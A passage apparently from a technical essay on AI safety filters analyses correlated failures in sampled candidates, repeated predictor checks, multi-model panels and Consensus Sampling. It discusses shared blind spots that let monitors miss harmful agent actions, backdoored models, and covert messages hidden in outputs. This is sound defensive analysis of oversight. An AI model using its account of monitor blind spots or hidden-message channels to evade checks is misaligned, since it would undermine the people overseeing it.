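*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned note submitted to the online forum LessWrong, argues that the bounds in the earlier paper are circular. They hold only if the list includes the true theory, and confirming that would require checking that the system's picture of the world is accurate wherever harm is possible. According to the note, this is the same problem the bounds were supposed to solve, and the guarantee disappears entirely if the true theory is not on the list. The note is a weak source, since LessWrong's automated filter rejected it under a rule against text written or edited with language models, but its objection deserves an answer.

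The best reply comes from Bengio and colleagues, whose 2026 paper makes the same assumption. They argue that a list can be broad enough to include the true theory without anyone inspecting the theories on it. Their list contains every causal model that can be written in natural language, mathematics or computer code of any length, and gives shorter models more prior weight. Every known scientific model could be written this way. If the world follows some model of this kind, the list includes it, even if nobody knows which one it is.

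This answers the circularity objection, but the bound also requires α to be smaller than the failure allowance times the true theory's prior weight. On such a broad list, that weight could be extremely small, and nobody knows how small. A safe α might then let in so many theories that the filter blocks nearly every action. No real network could represent the whole list, so a working system might still leave out the true theory.

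The earlier paper partly answers the claim that no guarantee remains when the true theory is missing. With independent data, the weight still concentrates on the theories that best match the observations. But a theory can match routine server logs very closely and still be wrong about what happens when someone deletes the backups. Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for bounds that need only partial theories, much as people imagine what could go wrong before a risky decision, and they list deriving such bounds as an open problem. For the disk agent, a partial theory might cover only whether another copy of the backups exists.

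## When all candidates fail together

The bound from the most cautious plausible theory holds even when every candidate has the same flaw, but no working system can compute it. In practical filters, the benefit of extra candidates depends on whether the generator fails occasionally on every request or nearly always on a few requests.

### The average of p^N

Let p be the probability that one sampled candidate is harmful for a particular request. Samples from separate calls are independent given the request, so all N of them are harmful with probability p^N. Because p differs between requests, the joint-failure rate over all requests is

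E[p^N],

where E stands for the average over requests. The bound that assumes independent failures uses (E[p])^N instead, which averages first and then raises the result to the power N. By Jensen's inequality, E[p^N] is larger for any N above one unless p is the same for every request.

With two samples, the gap between the two formulas is exactly the variance of p:

E[p²] = (E[p])² + Var(p).

Failures are correlated whenever p varies across requests. The correlation between two samples for the same request is Var(p) / (E[p] · (1 − E[p])), which ranges from 0, when p is the same for every request, to 1, when every request has a p of either 0 or 1.

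Three hypothetical generators each produce a harmful candidate 20% of the time, averaged over requests. For the first, the probability p that a candidate is harmful is 0.2 on every request. For the second, p varies between requests according to a Beta distribution (a standard family of distributions on values from 0 to 1) with parameters 0.2 and 0.8, so it is below 1% for 37% of requests and above 90% for about 4%. The third produces only harmful candidates on one request in five and no harmful candidates on the rest.

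| Generator | Correlation | Both of 2 harmful | All 5 harmful | All 10 harmful | All 100 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same p everywhere | 0 | 4% | 0.032% | 0.00001% | Practically 0% |
| Beta(0.2, 0.8) | 0.5 | 12% | 5.9% | 3.4% | 0.55% |
| p is 1 or 0 | 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

For the second generator, the five-sample figure is a product of five fractions:

0.2/1 × 1.2/2 × 2.2/3 × 3.2/4 × 4.2/5 = 0.059.

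Each fraction is the chance that the next sample is harmful if all the earlier ones were. This chance starts at 20%, jumps to 60% after one harmful sample and reaches 84% after four, because each harmful sample makes it more likely that the request is difficult. This generator would need about 3,500 samples per request to reach the joint-failure rate that the first generator reaches with five.

An operator who measures only the average rate of harm cannot tell these generators apart. Drawing two samples per request would distinguish them, since both samples are harmful in 4%, 12% or 20% of cases depending on the generator, but the two-sample rate does not determine the five-sample rate. With an average of 20% and a two-sample rate of 12%, the five-sample rate can be anywhere from 2.6% to 11.1%. It is 2.6% if p is 0.6 for a third of requests and 0 for the rest, and 11.1% if p is 1 for one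 request in nine and 0.1 for the rest. It is safer to draw five samples for each past request and count how often all five fail, as Quach and colleagues do when they calibrate their sampling process.

### Harm rates for individual requests

Most safety tests sample one answer per request, so they reveal little about how p varies. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests from each of five small safety-trained models. One request was for help with an email that tricks people into revealing their banking details. None of the requests used a jailbreak, which is wording meant to defeat a model's safety training. Another language model judged whether each answer was harmful.

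When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it answered each request 10,000 times by random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models on both measures, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Olmo gave no harmful answer in 10,000 attempts to about 82% of the requests, so p, the chance that a sampled answer is harmful, is below roughly 0.03% for most of these. For the rare requests where even the most probable answer was harmful, p is probably far higher.

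Rewording a request slightly also changes p. The researchers had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary rewordings of nearly every request. Qwen2.5-7B had an estimated 0.02% chance of answering harmfully when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 45% chance when asked "How can xenophobic beliefs be most potently spread?" With the second wording, the chance that five samples are all harmful is 1.8%, whereas with the original it is practically zero. This was the worst of the 25 rewordings, but a service with many users will receive many wordings of the same question.

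Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate small probabilities without sampling 10,000 answers each time. They altered the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that produces harmful answers more often, and sampled from that version. They then weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the unsafe version, so an answer that the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to write counts as one thousandth of an answer. With 1,000 samples per request, most estimates closely matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Some of the published estimates are as low as five in a trillion, which is too low to check by direct sampling.

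The same estimates help forecast rare bad requests. If a share F of requests has a p below some level, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds that level is 1 − F^n. Suppose one request in 1,000 has a p above 0.9. A service that receives 1,000 requests a day then has a 63% chance of receiving at least one such request each day, and five samples for that request would all be harmful at least 59% of the time. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their rewordings to forecast the worst cases among the other 70%, with good results. They split the rewordings at random, so most of the forecast requests probably closely resembled some of those used to make the forecast, which would make them easier to forecast than a new kind of request.

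All five models answered single questions without a reasoning step, so the figures do not apply to agents, but they make it hard to defend the assumption that p is the same for all requests.

### Why a request can defeat every sample

Candidates can fail together when their shared prompt contains a false statement. Suppose a former employee wrote in a note in /backups/active/ that the directory holds temporary files and is safe to delete. The agent includes the note in the prompt, and all five sampled candidates delete the directory. Drawing more samples from the same prompt does not help, but removing or checking the note might.

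The mistake can also come from the model itself. For example, it may interpret "active" backups as unfinished even though the prompt contains nothing false. Random sampling changes the wording of the command more easily than it changes the model's interpretation of the directory.

Some tasks have no harmless solution. In the disk example, the four candidates that leave the backups alone free 200 GB in total. If the administrator asks for 300 GB and there is nothing else to delete, every command that meets the request destroys backups. A better generator cannot solve this, so the system should abstain or propose freeing less.

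The last cause is too little variety in sampling. Developers control variety mainly through a setting called temperature. Lowering it makes improbable choices rarer. At temperature 0, the model always makes its most probable choice, so five samples are usually five copies of the same command.

Lowering the temperature can reduce the average rate of harm and still make joint failure more common. Suppose the generator samples from two commands, one harmful and one harmless, and the more likely command has a probability of 0.9 at temperature 1. The harmful command is the more likely one for one request in eight. On average, 20% of candidates are harmful, and all five are harmful for 7.4% of requests. At temperature 0.5, the more likely command's probability rises to 0.988. The average share of harmful candidates falls to 13.4%, but all five are harmful for 11.8% of requests. A developer who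 tunes the temperature on single answers would choose 0.5, which more often leaves a five-candidate filter with no harmless command to select.

### Repeated votes from one model

How much variety repeated samples really have is measurable. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on whether to approve or reject an item with a known correct answer. The items came from four areas:

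- 400 factual claims, each with a piece of evidence that supports or refutes it
- 400 worked solutions to school mathematics problems, half of them with a planted arithmetic error
- 357 short programs, 157 of them with a change that makes them fail an official test
- 400 answers to questions that invite common misconceptions

Each model voted once on every item at temperature 0 and three times at temperature 0.7. Li and Hai then estimated how strongly the votes depend on each other, separately for good and bad items. Their model gives every vote a hidden score,

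Z = √ρ · W + √(1 − ρ) · ε,

where W is a random component that all votes on an item share, ε is one that belongs to the single vote, and ρ is the latent correlation. A vote is an approval if its score falls below a cutoff. At ρ = 0 the votes are independent, and at ρ = 1 they are identical.

For repeated samples from the same model, the median latent correlation across models and areas was 1.00 and the mean was 0.84. Taking the majority of three samples instead of a single vote reduced the loss by only 0.001 on average, where loss is the share of good items that the vote rejects plus a weighted share of bad items that it approves. Majority voting had an average loss of about 0.60 across all the committees in the main comparison, including those that mix models. For three samples of one model, choosing a better voting threshold than a simple majority lowered the loss by only 2%.

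A latent correlation of 0.84 is close to full dependence. If a single vote wrongly approves 20% of bad items, all five votes approve about 8.5% of them at this correlation, compared with 0.032% if the votes were independent. Even a majority of an unlimited number of votes would still wrongly approve about 18%.

These measurements concern verdicts, most of them a single word, and sampling can change little when the choice is between "approve" and "reject". The median of 1.00 is also the highest value the estimation method allows, and the method excludes models that approve or reject nearly everything. When five of the models reasoned step by step before voting on 200 factual claims, the correlation on false claims fell from 1.00 to 0.80 (95% interval 0.60 to 0.98). Longer outputs such as commands probably vary more. Still, the result applies directly to a filter that samples a short verdict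 from its predictor several times.

### When the predictor misses the generator's errors

When a filter is allowed to abstain, joint failure is most dangerous if it comes from a shared blind spot, a kind of error that the generator tends to make and the predictor tends to miss. The false note in the backup directory can create a shared blind spot if the predictor also reads the note, as can a misreading of "active" if the same language model is both generator and predictor.

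*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) cites evidence from Ken Tsui that such blind spots are large. Fourteen open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors when checking their work but caught the same errors when someone else presented them.

Average error rates can look good even when the two models make the same mistakes on some requests. Suppose that for 990 of every 1,000 requests, 10% of candidates are harmful and the predictor accepts 5% of the harmful ones. For the other ten, both models misread the directory name, so every candidate deletes the backups and the predictor accepts them all. Over all requests, 10.9% of candidates are harmful, and the predictor accepts 13.7% of these. The operator draws candidates until one passes three checks by the predictor, then runs it. If each check accepts 90% of harmless commands, an operator who treats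 all errors as independent would calculate that 0.04% of the commands run are harmful. The real figure is 1%, because the ten misread requests always end in a deletion. Neither more candidates nor more checks by the same predictor would lower it.

### Why repeated checks stop helping

Han analyzes the general case of a system that releases an answer only if it passes k checks in a row. The same argument applies to actions. Let α be the probability that a single check accepts a particular harmful action. This probability is near 0 for an obvious threat and near 1 for an action in the predictor's blind spot.

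Given the action, the checks are independent, so all k accept it with probability α^k. Over all the generator's harmful actions, the share that gets through is E[α^k]. This is the formula for joint failure again, with repeated checks in place of repeated candidates. If every harmless action passes, Bayes' rule gives

odds after k checks = odds before checking / E[α^k],

where the odds are those of a harmless action against a harmful one.

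If α were the same for every harmful action, each check would multiply the odds by the same factor, 1/α, and the risk would fall exponentially. *Odds Law* derives this result for independent checks and leaves partly correlated ones as an open problem. When α varies, check number k + 1 multiplies the odds by

E[α^k] / E[α^(k + 1)].

This factor is one divided by the average α of the harmful actions that have passed k checks. Actions with a low α have mostly failed a check already, so this average rises with every round, and each new check adds less evidence than the one before.

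Suppose 20% of candidates are harmful. A check accepts 90% of these with probability 0.1 and always accepts the remaining 10%.

| Checks | Harmful candidates that pass all checks | Harmful share of released actions | Harmful share if all errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 10.9% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 10.1% | 2.5% | 0.17% |
| 5 | 10.0% | 2.4% | 0.006% |

The first check stops 81% of the harmful candidates, the second stops 43% of those left, and the third stops 7% of the rest. Almost all the harmful candidates that remain are in the predictor's blind spot. If the predictor always accepts a share s of harmful candidates, repeated checks can multiply the odds that an accepted candidate is harmless by at most 1/s, which is ten here.

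If every harmful action has some chance of rejection, there is no limit to how far more checks can reduce errors, but the reduction can be slow. In Han's example, half of all answers are wrong, one check accepts 30% of the wrong ones, and two checks of the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. After five checks, 4.7% of the released answers are wrong, about 20 times the 0.24% expected if the checks were independent. After ten, 1.8% are wrong, about 3,000 times the rate expected under independence. Once the number of checks in this example is large, doubling it divides the error rate by only about three.

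An operator who pays for each check also faces a higher bill. In Han's example, if a correct release is worth 1,000 times the price of one check, the best number of checks is 15, compared with six if the checks were independent. An operator who used the formula for independent checks would therefore stop too early and believe the result is much safer than it is.

### When more checks make things worse

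Real predictors also reject harmless actions, so extra checks can make the results worse. In a second example by Han, a check accepts on average 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Some wrong answers pass nearly every time, but very few correct ones do. The share of released answers that are correct rises from 69% after one check to 79% after five, then falls to 62% after twenty, because a long series of checks removes most of the correct answers and leaves the wrong ones that nearly always pass.

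Han suggests that if the system can generate a new answer after each rejection, false rejections only cause delay. But retrying does not change the share of wrong answers among those that pass, because the new answers face the same checks. In this example, with twenty checks, 38% of the released answers would still be wrong. The number of checks should therefore come from a test on past cases, even when computation is cheap.

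Majority voting has a related weakness. When each check misjudges an item more than half the time, adding votes makes the wrong verdict more likely. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *VSTRESS*, simulated checks that were wrong 65% of the time. Taking the majority of five lowered accuracy from 36% to 24%. A predictor accurate enough to deploy may still be wrong that often on one kind of request.

### Estimating the overlap from past verdicts

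Han's formulas are theorems whose main assumption is that all checks of a given action are independent and have the same probability of accepting it. This assumption suits repeated samples from one predictor with fixed instructions, but not a series of different predictors, which may each have their own blind spots.

To apply the formulas, a developer must measure how α varies. The test cases must be the generator's own errors, because a predictor may easily catch planted mistakes but still miss the ones the generator tends to make. Two verdicts per error are enough to estimate the correlation. Suppose a predictor checks each of 1,000 harmful commands twice, accepting 30% of them on a single check and 153 of them both times. If the two verdicts were independent, it would accept about 90 both times. The correlation is therefore (0.153 − 0.09) / (0.3 × 0.7), or 0.3.

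The ceiling is much harder to measure. Han simulated one predictor that always accepts 10% of the errors and another that accepts the same 10% with probability 0.97. With unlimited checks, the first system cannot exceed 91% correct answers, while the second approaches 100%. Five verdicts per error produced almost the same data in both cases, and it took fifty to distinguish them. Few developers will run fifty checks on every known error, so they will rarely know whether their predictor always accepts certain errors or only almost always does.

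Han's tests all use verdicts simulated from the model itself. They confirm that the estimates recover a correlation when one exists. For example, with eight verdicts on each of 4,000 simulated errors, the method predicted 95.4% correct answers after five checks, and the true figure was 95.3%. How α varies for a real generator and predictor has not yet been measured, and Han describes that work as in progress. The high correlations that Li and Hai found suggest that the slowdown will be severe for short verdicts.

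### Agreement as a misleading signal

The consistency check of Hammar and colleagues can miss shared errors because they also produce agreement. Hu and colleagues simulated five checks that are each wrong about 35% of the time, and increased the chance that the last four copy the first. Their system abstains unless at least four checks agree.

| Chance that the other checks copy the first | Accuracy of the majority on all items | Items with a verdict | Accuracy of those verdicts |
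|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77% | 49% | 89% |
| 25% | 74% | 61% | 83% |
| 50% | 71% | 74% | 76% |
| 75% | 68% | 87% | 70% |
| 100% | 66% | 100% | 66% |

As the checks become copies of one another, the system abstains less often, but the error rate of its verdicts triples. An operator who watches only the abstention rate would think the filter was improving. Elementary probability gives nearly the same figures for the first and last rows, so the pattern does not depend on the details of the simulation.

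Under some conditions, unanimous approval is weaker evidence that a command is harmless than near-unanimous approval. Suppose nine checks each independently approve a harmless command with probability 0.8 and a harmful one with probability 0.1, except that one harmful command in ten is in the blind spot and passes every check. All nine checks approve 13% of the harmless commands and 10% of the harmful ones, so unanimous approval is almost no evidence that a command is harmless. Exactly eight approve 30% of the harmless commands and fewer than one in ten million of the harmful ones, because a single rejection rules out the blind spot.

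Li and Hai prove that unanimity can be a warning when votes depend on each other more for bad items than for good ones. In their data, the correlations for bad and good items were nearly equal on average for pairs of different models, so a developer should test for the effect before treating unanimity as a warning.

### Auditing repeated checks

Hu and colleagues propose an audit to test whether repeated checks help. The system records each verdict, its cost, any failed call and the final decision. It adds the true outcomes only after locking this record, so that nobody can adjust a decision to fit them. The audit then compares five checks with one, and reports accuracy over all items, the share of items that received a verdict, and accuracy among those items.

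When Hu and colleagues tested real verifiers, one call had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on good and bad items) of 71.9%. Five calls to the same verifier reached 72.2%, at almost five times the cost. The gain is well within the margin of error and is consistent with the tiny benefit that Li and Hai measured. The test is weak evidence on its own because Hu and colleagues do not name the verifiers. Some of their other tables are also hard to trust. Their results for three supposedly different kinds of dependence match the middle rows of the copying simulation to four decimal places. In another table, repeated calls to one model have the most overlap in errors but the lowest correlation.

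The method for deciding whether to buy another check is sound in principle. It values a check by

I(Y; V_j | V_S),

the information that the verdict V_j of a new check would give about the true outcome Y, beyond what the existing verdicts V_S already give. The developers estimate this quantity from past cases, subtract a margin for uncertainty and divide by the price of the check. If no available check is worth its price, the system stops and decides, or abstains. A second call to an accurate predictor may score close to zero because it would repeat the first. A cruder check that looks up which backups exist could score much higher, since it can catch a misreading of the directory name.

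Each approach used about 5,120 calls in total. One check per item gave a balanced accuracy of 60.5% over 5,120 items, and five checks per item gave 63.8% over 1,024 items. The method averaged 3.4 checks per item and reached 65.4% over 1,497 items. These differences are small, and Hu and colleagues give no margins of error for them.

Estimates from past cases can go out of date, so the system compares recent verdicts with earlier ones and raises an alarm if the rate of approvals, disagreements or failed calls has changed. After an alarm, it stops using its estimates and goes back to a fixed stopping rule. The alarm does not use the true outcomes, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, so it can miss a change that does not affect any of the three rates. For example, if the company moves its only backups into a directory that used to hold temporary files, the agent may keep proposing to empty the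 directory and every check may keep approving, as they did when the command was harmless.

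## Using several different models

Samples from one model share its mistakes, as do repeated checks by one predictor, but different models might make different mistakes. An operator could ask five companies' models for one disk command each, or have one company's model propose commands and another's predict their outcomes. If the models were equally reliable and their errors were independent of one another, the bound p^N would hold even if each model always gave the same answer to the same request.

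### How often models share a wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for such independence in two public leaderboards, which record how models answer multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

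Random choice is a lenient standard, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others, and two people who have never met might both pick it. For a filter, though, the agreement matters more than the reason for it.

A shared developer raised the agreement rate by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm, and a shared base architecture raised it by 7.6 points on Hugging Face. Two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed more often than two average models, by about 13.5 points on Helm and 5 points on Hugging Face. An operator who replaces two mediocre models with two good ones therefore gets fewer errors, but the two models will have a larger share of the remaining errors in common.

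Models from different companies may not make independent errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between them.

Shared mistakes also make it harder for one model to check another. In a second test, a judge model answered each question itself and marked other models' answers correct if they matched its own. The judges consistently overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because they accepted any wrong answer they had also given. Suppose a judge errs on 20% of all questions, but on half of those the generator gets wrong, and picks the same wrong option 60% of the time when both err. It then accepts 30% of the generator's wrong answers. If their errors were unrelated and the judge chose among three wrong options at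 random, it would accept 6.7%.

These leaderboards cover models from 2025 or earlier, but newer models behave similarly. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on 305 four-option questions. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Models of similar ability gave the most similar answers, regardless of who made them. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's answers were more like Gemini 3.1 Pro's than Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

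A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone reached 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues attribute the shortfall to correlated errors. Correlation must play a large part, because 15 independent voters with the same average accuracy, about 75%, would reach a correct majority on about 98% of questions. Equal weighting probably explains some of the shortfall too, since the vote counted the weakest model's answers, which were 57.7% accurate, as much as the strongest's. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, and an operator needs an answer key to know which single model is best.

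All 15 models failed on five of the questions, or 1.6% of the total. If their errors were independent, the chance of all 15 failing on any given question would be about three in ten billion. Some of the five questions may be unfair, since one refers to a document that the models never received and the researchers classify another as ambiguous. Even if only one of the five is a genuine failure, the estimate based on independence is too low by a factor of millions.

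### Questions that defeat every model

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) uses β for the rate at which all models fail on the same question. If a system must return one of the models' answers, its accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β, whether it votes, sends each question to one chosen model, or ranks the answers. For a filter that draws one candidate from each model, β is the rate at which all the candidates fail.

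| Task | Questions | All models wrong | 95% interval for β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, 67 models | 330 | 17 (5.2%) | 3.0% to 8.1% |
| Programming contests, 18 models | 63 | 5 (7.9%) | 2.6% to 17.6% |
| Graduate science, multiple choice, 52 models | 130 | 0 | Below 3% |
| Graduate science, free response | 79 | 10 (12.7%) | 6.2% to 22.0% |

The last row uses questions from the same science test with the answer options removed. With the options, at least one model answered each of the 79 questions correctly, partly because some model in a large group will guess correctly from a short list. An agent has no such list when it writes a command, so results like the 1.6% from Colombian law probably understate how often a group of agents would fail together.

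These rates are based on small counts, and a question with a faulty reference answer would also count as a failure of every model. Even so, the mathematics result is a concern for small groups, because any five of the 67 models also fail together on those 17 problems, and probably on others.

Developers usually measure how different their models are by the correlation between pairs. Chen proves that these correlations cannot determine β for three or more models. Suppose models A, B and C each fail on half of all questions, and the questions fall into four equally large groups. In one case, all three models fail on the first group, and a different model fails alone on each of the other three. In another case, no model fails on the first group, and a different pair fails on each of the other three. Every pair fails together on 25% of questions in both cases, but all three models fail together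 on 25% of questions in the first case and on none in the second.

Estimates based on pairwise correlations can substantially understate how often all the models fail together. Chen fitted the same kind of hidden-score model that Li and Hai used for votes. With the measured latent correlation of 0.78, it predicts that all 67 language models fail on 2.1% of the mathematics problems, but the observed rate was 5.2%. The prediction is accurate for two language models and gets worse as the group grows, because some problems are hard for every model in a way that pairwise figures do not capture. As with samples from one model, counting joint failures on past cases is safer.

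A large potential gain from using several models does not help much if the system cannot choose the right model for each question. On an easier set of questions, a perfect choice among 15 models would have raised accuracy from 92.3% to 96.7%. Chen tested four programs that choose a model after reading only the question, and none achieved more than a tenth of this gain. One of them, a language model that received a description of every model's strengths, sent all questions to the same model. A filter that sees the candidate outputs has more information, so this result does not rule out better selection by an outcome predictor.

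Mixing models helps modestly if they are about equally good. Chen compared votes among three similarly accurate models with votes among three samples from the best of them. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between samples from one model, and the mixed group was 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average. On mathematics, the advantage was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance. When the models differed in quality, three-model votes on the harder questions were on average 10 points less accurate than the best model in the group, because two weak models can outvote a strong one.

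### Panels of judges

The same problem affects a filter that uses models from several companies to judge whether a candidate is acceptable. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model classified the first sentence as implying the second, contradicting it, or doing neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen.

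Kohli measures a panel's independence by its effective number of votes,

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and φ = 0.391, this is 9 / 4.128, or 2.18. The average of the nine votes is therefore about as noisy as the average of two independent votes. At this correlation, no number of additional judges could raise the figure above 1/φ, or 2.6.

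The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%. In Kohli's simulation, independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two other sets of sentences and a test of choosing the better of two replies, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. With one exception, more complex ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. The exception was an unstable method that did better on one dataset but worse than a simple majority on another. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

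Unanimous approval gives a filter less assurance when its judges make correlated errors. All nine judges agreed on 319 items, and 9.1% of these verdicts were wrong, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings that most people happened not to share. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine votes carried only as much information as 2.67 independent ones.

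Choosing judges from different companies did not prevent correlated errors. In each of the three most strongly correlated pairs, the two judges came from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation (0.60). When Kohli kept only the best judge from each company, the effective number of votes fell from 2.18 to 1.93. This agrees with the finding that accurate models tend to make the same mistakes, and it may help explain why Zhao and colleagues found no benefit from having a different model check the agent's actions.

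A panel of models can still be worthwhile when its members' errors are correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses language models to label data for online shops, reports that 21 combinations of models and prompts were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. The two studies found different benefits from using models from different companies, so an operator would have to measure the correlation on cases from the filter's own task.

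### Accepting only what several models could have written

Votes and judges depend on someone recognising a bad output, but some dangers are invisible to any reader, such as a message hidden in an ordinary-looking image or a flaw carefully planted in a long program. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a method for such cases that does not predict outcomes. It uses the probability that each model assigns to an output, and accepts the output only if several models could plausibly have produced it.

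The operator has k models and believes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. Consensus Sampling then works as follows:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it produce an output y.
2. Ask every model for the probability with which it would have produced y.
3. Calculate A(y), the average of all k probabilities, and B(y), the average of the s lowest.
4. Release y with probability B(y) / A(y).
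5. If y is rejected, start again with a new output. After R rejections, abstain.

In an invented version of the disk example, models A and B are safe, but model C nearly always deletes the backups. The operator sets s = 2.

| Command | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average of all three | Average of lowest two | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the active backups | 1% | 1% | 90% | 30.7% | 1% | 3.3% |
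| Compress old logs | 59% | 49% | 5% | 37.7% | 27% | 72% |
| Delete unused images | 40% | 50% | 5% | 31.7% | 22.5% | 71% |

A system that ran the command proposed by a randomly chosen model would delete the backups in 30.7% of cases. Consensus Sampling with up to five rounds deletes them in 1.9% of cases and abstains in 3.0%, without requiring any part of the system to recognize backups.

### Why the risk stays within R times that of the safest models

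The main theorem states that the probability of a harmful output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. The proof is short:

1. In any one round, the chance of drawing y is A(y) and the chance of then accepting it is B(y) / A(y). The chance of releasing y is the product, B(y).
2. There are at most R rounds, so the chance of ever releasing y is at most R · B(y).
3. B(y) averages the s lowest probabilities for y. The average over any other choice of s models, including the s safest, is at least as high.
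4. Adding up over all harmful outputs gives at most R times the average risk of the s safest models.

The proof does not assume that the models fail independently, and it applies to every possible definition of harm at once. It also allows the other models to behave in any way. If an attacker plants a backdoor (a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour) in one of three models, the two clean models still determine the bound.

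Kalai and colleagues also show that the procedure is equivalent to drawing R outputs from the safe models and letting the unsafe models influence only which of those outputs, if any, the system releases. The theorem therefore resembles the bound Np, which allows for the worst possible choice among N candidates. The equivalence also means that an unsafe model can pass on at most log₂(R + 1) bits of secret information, about 3.5 for R = 10.

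The chance of releasing something in a given round is Z, the sum of B(y) over all possible outputs. Z measures how much the models overlap. It is 1 if all models have identical probabilities and 0 if, for every output, at least s models would never produce it. The system abstains only if it rejects R outputs in a row, so

probability of abstention = (1 − Z)^R.

Suppose R = 10, the safe models have an average risk of 0.0001, and Z = 0.3. The probability of harm is then at most 10 × 0.0001, or 0.1%, and the system abstains in 0.7^10, or about 2.8%, of cases. The same analysis also shows that the probability of harm never exceeds the safe models' average risk divided by Z, which is 0.033% here, however many rounds there are. The operator could therefore allow more rounds to reduce abstention and still stay within this second bound. The bound with R can be computed without knowing Z, which can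 differ from prompt to prompt.

For a given set of models, no other method can achieve both a lower abstention rate and a lower worst-case risk factor.

### Where consensus is missing or wrong

The method requires safe models that overlap. If a majority of the models are safe, the unsafe ones cannot make the system abstain every time. For example, if two of three models are safe and their overlap is 0.2, Z is at least 0.1, and the system abstains at most 35% of the time with ten rounds and 4% with thirty. Without a safe majority, the bound on harm still holds, but the unsafe models may be able to make the system abstain every time by assigning zero probability to the safe models' outputs.

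Models overlap very little on long texts, because small differences in wording and punctuation add up. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which this was true even of models trained in the same way. The method therefore suits short or tightly constrained outputs, such as a yes-or-no decision or a command from a fixed menu. It is also harder to apply to an agent that reasons in writing before it acts, because the probability of the agent's command is a sum over every line of reasoning that could lead to it, and nobody can calculate that sum exactly.

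Kalai and colleagues suggest ways to increase overlap. Several large models could each write a short hint for a small, trusted model, which then produces the output. The operator could also multiply every acceptance probability by a fixed factor, capping the result at 1. A factor of eight makes abstention much rarer when overlap is low, but it also makes the bound on harm eight times as high.

The other limit is more serious for ordinary mistakes. If all three models read "active" as unfinished and give the deletion a probability of 90%, Consensus Sampling accepts it every time it comes up. The theorem remains true, but the average risk of the safest models is then 90%, so the bound is useless. The shared wrong answers in the studies above are errors of this kind, and the method treats them as consensus. The method is better suited to harm that only one or two models would cause, such as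 a planted backdoor. Kalai and colleagues make a similar distinction for jailbreaks, because some work on many companies' models at once.

As with a quantilizer, the bound covers one prompt at a time, so the risk adds up over a task.

### Tests with hidden messages

Kalai and colleagues ran two small experiments. The first used three sources of random 64-bit strings, two safe and one unsafe. One safe source was perfectly random, and the other slightly favoured ones over zeros. The unsafe source hid a secret of 1 to 16 bits at fixed positions. Consensus Sampling suppressed long secrets much more strongly than short ones, as the theorem predicts, because a safe source produces a one-bit secret by chance half the time and a 16-bit secret about once in 65,000 attempts.

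The second experiment used Janus-Pro-7B, an image-generation model. Two sources produced ordinary images, and a third hid a made-up credit card number in images that looked equally ordinary. Across 30 prompts, Consensus Sampling never released an image with a hidden number, whereas picking a source at random would release one a third of the time. Consensus Sampling abstained on 37% of prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four.

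With only 30 prompts, a true failure rate of up to 12% is compatible with these results. The set-up was also very favourable to the algorithm. The two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the third gave zero probability to any image other than its own. Z is therefore about one half, which by itself predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%, roughly the rates observed. The experiment shows that the algorithm works as designed but does not test whether separately developed models overlap enough.

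### Removing abstention

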